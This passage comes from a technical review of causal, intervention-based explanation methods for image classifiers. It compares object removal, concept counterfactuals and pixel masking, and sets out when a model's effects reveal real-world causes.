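In some newer methods, changing one concept can also change others. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) combine a classifier, an image generator and a causal model of the concepts in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. They tested this method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "young" and "wearing glasses". Making a person old in the causal model also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and the generator changes the photograph accordingly, but making the hair grey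 does not change the person's age.

A feature's score is its probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that intervening on the feature would have changed the classifier's decision about this image. Suppose making a person old would turn their hair grey with probability 0.6, and the classifier uses only hair colour. Old age then scores 0.6 and grey hair scores 1. Age's score comes entirely from its effect on hair, and masking leaves out this kind of mediated influence.

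In the paper's examples, adding glasses did not make the classifier call either of two people old, but adding grey hair made it call the man old. A language model chose the directions of the causal links, under a few constraints set by the researchers. A wrong link would give a wrong explanation, even though anyone can observe the classifier's output. When the exact functions in the causal model are unknown, Bjøru and colleagues can compute a range instead of a single probability, but the range still depends on the graph of causal links.

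*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) removes objects from images without using a causal model. A vision-language model names the concepts in a picture, a second model finds the region each one occupies, and a third fills that region in from its surroundings. Each concept's score is the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. For ResNet50, removing the most important concept lowered confidence by an average of 93.9%, compared with 84.1% for CE-FAM, a method that uses the network's activations. However, the comparison allowed any region smaller than 99% of the image and did not correct for size, which gives an advantage to methods that select larger regions.

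Russo and colleagues adjusted for region size when ranking concepts for classifiers that match images with text. Removing just one of the top three concepts cut one such classifier's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23. Removing random regions of the same size would show how much of this drop is due to the choice of concept. For pictures of volleyball, one classifier's top concepts included "youth", which has no region apart from the young person. Because the method removes concepts by changing pixels, painting over the mouth to remove a smile would leave the eyes unchanged.

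*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier into a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Users switch concepts on or off, and the design takes into account correlations between features, which may not be causal. Grey hair correlates with wrinkles, so switching on grey hair could also add wrinkles, even though dyeing someone's hair grey does not cause them.

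*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats pixels as causally independent and looks for roughly the smallest change to the fewest pixels that alters a classifier's diagnosis. In one example, the classifier missed a tumour in a brain scan. The method finds a change that would have been enough for the classifier to report a tumour, but this change need not look like one.

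### Masking is an intervention too

Granger-based explanations that mask pixels are also interventional, because setting a pixel to zero is the intervention do(x = 0). Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe perturbation methods as measuring individual causal effects, meaning the output with an input set to some value minus the output without the change. Retraining the model without a feature is different, because it does not set any input.

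| Method | What changes | New value | What follows | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granger's test | The information available to a new forecaster | None | Nothing | Error |
| CXPlain | An input or block of pixels | Zero or the mean | Nothing | Error |
| Average causal effect | An input | Each value in its range | Nothing, unless outputs become inputs | Output |
| Autoencoded concepts | A map inside the network | Zero | Later layers | Output |
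| CaCE | A concept | Present or absent | The pixels it affects | Output |
| Causal model of concepts | A concept | A chosen value | Its pixels and the concepts it affects | Whether the decision changes |
| Object removal | A region of the image | Inpainted surroundings | Nothing | Output |

Only Granger's test uses the order of events in time to infer the direction of influence. In the other methods, the direction is known because the experimenter controls the input, though this applies only within the model.

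### From the model to the world

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, examined when an effect in a model reveals a cause in the world. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in every case, hold the other features fixed and average the changes in the predicted probability. According to their first theorem, this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

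- the model has learned the exact conditional probabilities;
- the data are faithful to the causal graph, so that they contain no independence that the graph does not imply;
- the data include every relevant variable;
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome.

A nonzero average identifies a direct cause under these conditions, but a zero average does not rule one out, because effects can cancel. Let x₂ be a fair coin toss, and let x₁ be 1 in 90% of cases when x₂ is 1 and in 30% when x₂ is 0. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0.1 if they agree. Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises this probability by 0.8 when x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 0.8 when x₂ is 1. The average change is zero, although x₁ is a direct cause and the data meet all the conditions. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this cancellation.

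When a direct cause is unobserved, Cheng and colleagues accept a recorded feature as a proxy for it. A barometer reading is a proxy for air pressure, so a nonzero effect of the reading on a rain forecast would count as a success, even though the barometer does not cause rain. If an unobserved cause has no recorded proxy, they reject any causal interpretation.

In their simulations, close to 100% of the direct causes had nonzero effects when the data were complete. With two to six unobserved causes that had no stand-in, the figure fell to between 69% and 86%. The printed formula divides the size of a union by the size of one of its parts, which cannot give less than 100%, so the researchers probably meant the intersection. With the intersection, the formula would account for missed causes but not false ones, so these figures don't measure how rare false causes are.

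Whether images meet the fourth condition depends on what the label means. Cheng and colleagues assume that a labelling process assigns the class based on the image, which makes the pixels causes of the label. If the label instead stands for the digit the writer intended or a disease shown in a scan, the digit or disease causes the pixels, and the theorem does not apply.

### Unrealistic inputs, generators and lists of concepts

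Changing one input while holding the rest fixed can create a case that never occurs. Cheng and colleagues' own test on simulated car insurance data, for example, codes each level of damage as a separate yes-or-no feature, so switching on "severe" while leaving "none" on describes a car with both severe damage and no damage. For generated images, Moraffah and colleagues describe a remedy that penalises images that an autoencoder trained on real data reconstructs poorly.

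Russo and colleagues answer the objection with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two sets of images. The distance between original and edited images was only 0.76 on one collection and 1.20 on another. They conclude that removing the objects caused the drops in confidence. But comparing whole sets can miss a visible flaw in a single image, and that flaw may have changed the prediction. A user may also want to test an unrealistic input, such as a reading from a faulty sensor or an image taken through a dirty camera lens.

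When the images are generated, the measured effect depends on both the generator and the classifier. If a generator also darkens the background when it removes a smile, the measured effect of smiling includes the classifier's response to the darker background. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their generator can learn such associations from the data and, for instance, add cars when it should add bicycles. On coloured digits, estimates from a convolutional generator were 8% to 49% closer to the exact values than those from a simpler one.

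Goyal and colleagues also propose two checks. Changing the digit itself should have a large effect, and they measured 0.152 where they expected at most about 0.2. Changing a random label should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. The second check is easy to pass because a random label correlates with nothing, so the generator can't confuse it with another concept. They acknowledge that passing both checks does not prove an estimate correct.

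The experiments by Bjøru and colleagues have a related difficulty. Their framework separates the concepts from everything else in the image and assumes the two are independent, but the experiments used the whole original photograph as "everything else". The generator therefore still received traces of the concepts it was supposed to change.

An incomplete list of concepts can hide what a classifier uses. Zečević and colleagues mention image classifiers that succeed by recognising watermarks. If such a classifier ignores the animal in a photograph, every concept on a list of body parts could have an effect of zero. Bjøru and colleagues therefore require a list comprehensive enough to reveal at least part of the classifier's reasoning. Russo and colleagues use a language model to propose concepts for each image, which helps only if the watermark is among them. Harradon and colleagues learn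 concepts from the network, but a person then has to work out what they represent. Masking blocks of pixels needs no list and could locate the watermark, though a person would still have to recognise it.
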